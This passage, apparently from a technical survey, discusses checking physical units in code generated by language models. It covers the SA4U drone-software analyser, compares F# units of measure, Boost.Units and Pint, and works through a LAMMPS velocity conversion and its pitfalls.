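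SA4U, from 2022, analyses drone control software. It takes units from the definitions of messages a drone exchanges with its ground station and from recordings of simulated flights, so programmers don't have to add anything to their code. It found 14 previously unknown errors in two popular open-source programs, ArduPilot and PX4.

There seems to be no comparable trial on machine-written code. None of the studies of generated code in this section ran a unit checker, and their lists of mistakes don't show how many it would have caught. Their examples suggest that unit inference could find a missing square or a confusion between cells and ångströms, provided that the script contains the calculation and not just its result. It would miss a speed of 2000 or a conductivity of 0.3, because a number on its own conflicts with nothing.

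Code written by language models may in one respect be easier to check for unit errors than code written by people, because models tend to choose descriptive variable names, which give a tool like Phys more evidence about units. But the names can be wrong. If a model stores kilometres per hour in a variable called `speed_mps`, a checker that relies on names will accept incorrect conversions and may report correct ones as errors.

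### Units in ordinary programming languages

A model can also write units into the code. Many languages have libraries or built-in features for this, which differ mainly in when they check the units.

| System | When it checks | Metres plus feet | Removing the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| F# units of measure | Before the program runs | Error | `float x` |
| Boost.Units for C++ | Before the program runs | Error without a conversion | `x.value()` |
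| Pint for Python | While the program runs | Converts automatically | `x.magnitude` |

In F#, units are part of the types of numbers. The compiler rejects version A if the function declares its result as a length:

```fsharp
let distance (v: float<m/s>) (a: float<m/s^2>) : float<m> =
    v / (2.0 * a)
```

F# also infers units by solving equations like those above, so a programmer can leave out many unit annotations. It removes the units after checking, so the program runs as fast as it would without them.

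Pint attaches units to values at run time. If `v` is a speed and `a` is an acceleration, `v / (2 * a) <= 35 * u.meter` compares a time with a length and stops the program with an error, but only when the program reaches that line. A mistake in a branch that handles a rare emergency can therefore go undetected if no test runs that branch. Equality checks are less safe than size comparisons because Pint treats a time and a length as unequal and continues, so a generated test that checks whether they differ would pass.

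Generated code is better checked before it runs, because a pipeline can then reject a file without running every branch. But Python is the more common language for scripts that set up simulations, and models' training data contains much more of it.

A LAMMPS script can't use any of these libraries, but a Python program that writes the script can:

```python
speed = 2 * u.km / u.s
vz = speed.m_as("angstrom/ps")
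script.write(f"velocity projectile set 0 0 {vz} sum yes units box\n")
```

The function `m_as` converts 2 km/s to ångströms per picosecond and returns the number without its unit, which is 20 apart from rounding. With `units box`, LAMMPS reads the number in those units rather than in lattice spacings per picosecond. The model can copy "2 km/s" from the task without doing any arithmetic, and a reader can compare the speed in the code with the one in the task.

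The last line can still introduce a unit error, because the conversion turns the speed back into an ordinary number. If the script sets `units real`, LAMMPS will read the 20 as ångströms per femtosecond, which is a thousand times too fast. The conversion and the `units` command should therefore be in one function that a person writes and tests once, so that the model only supplies quantities with units.
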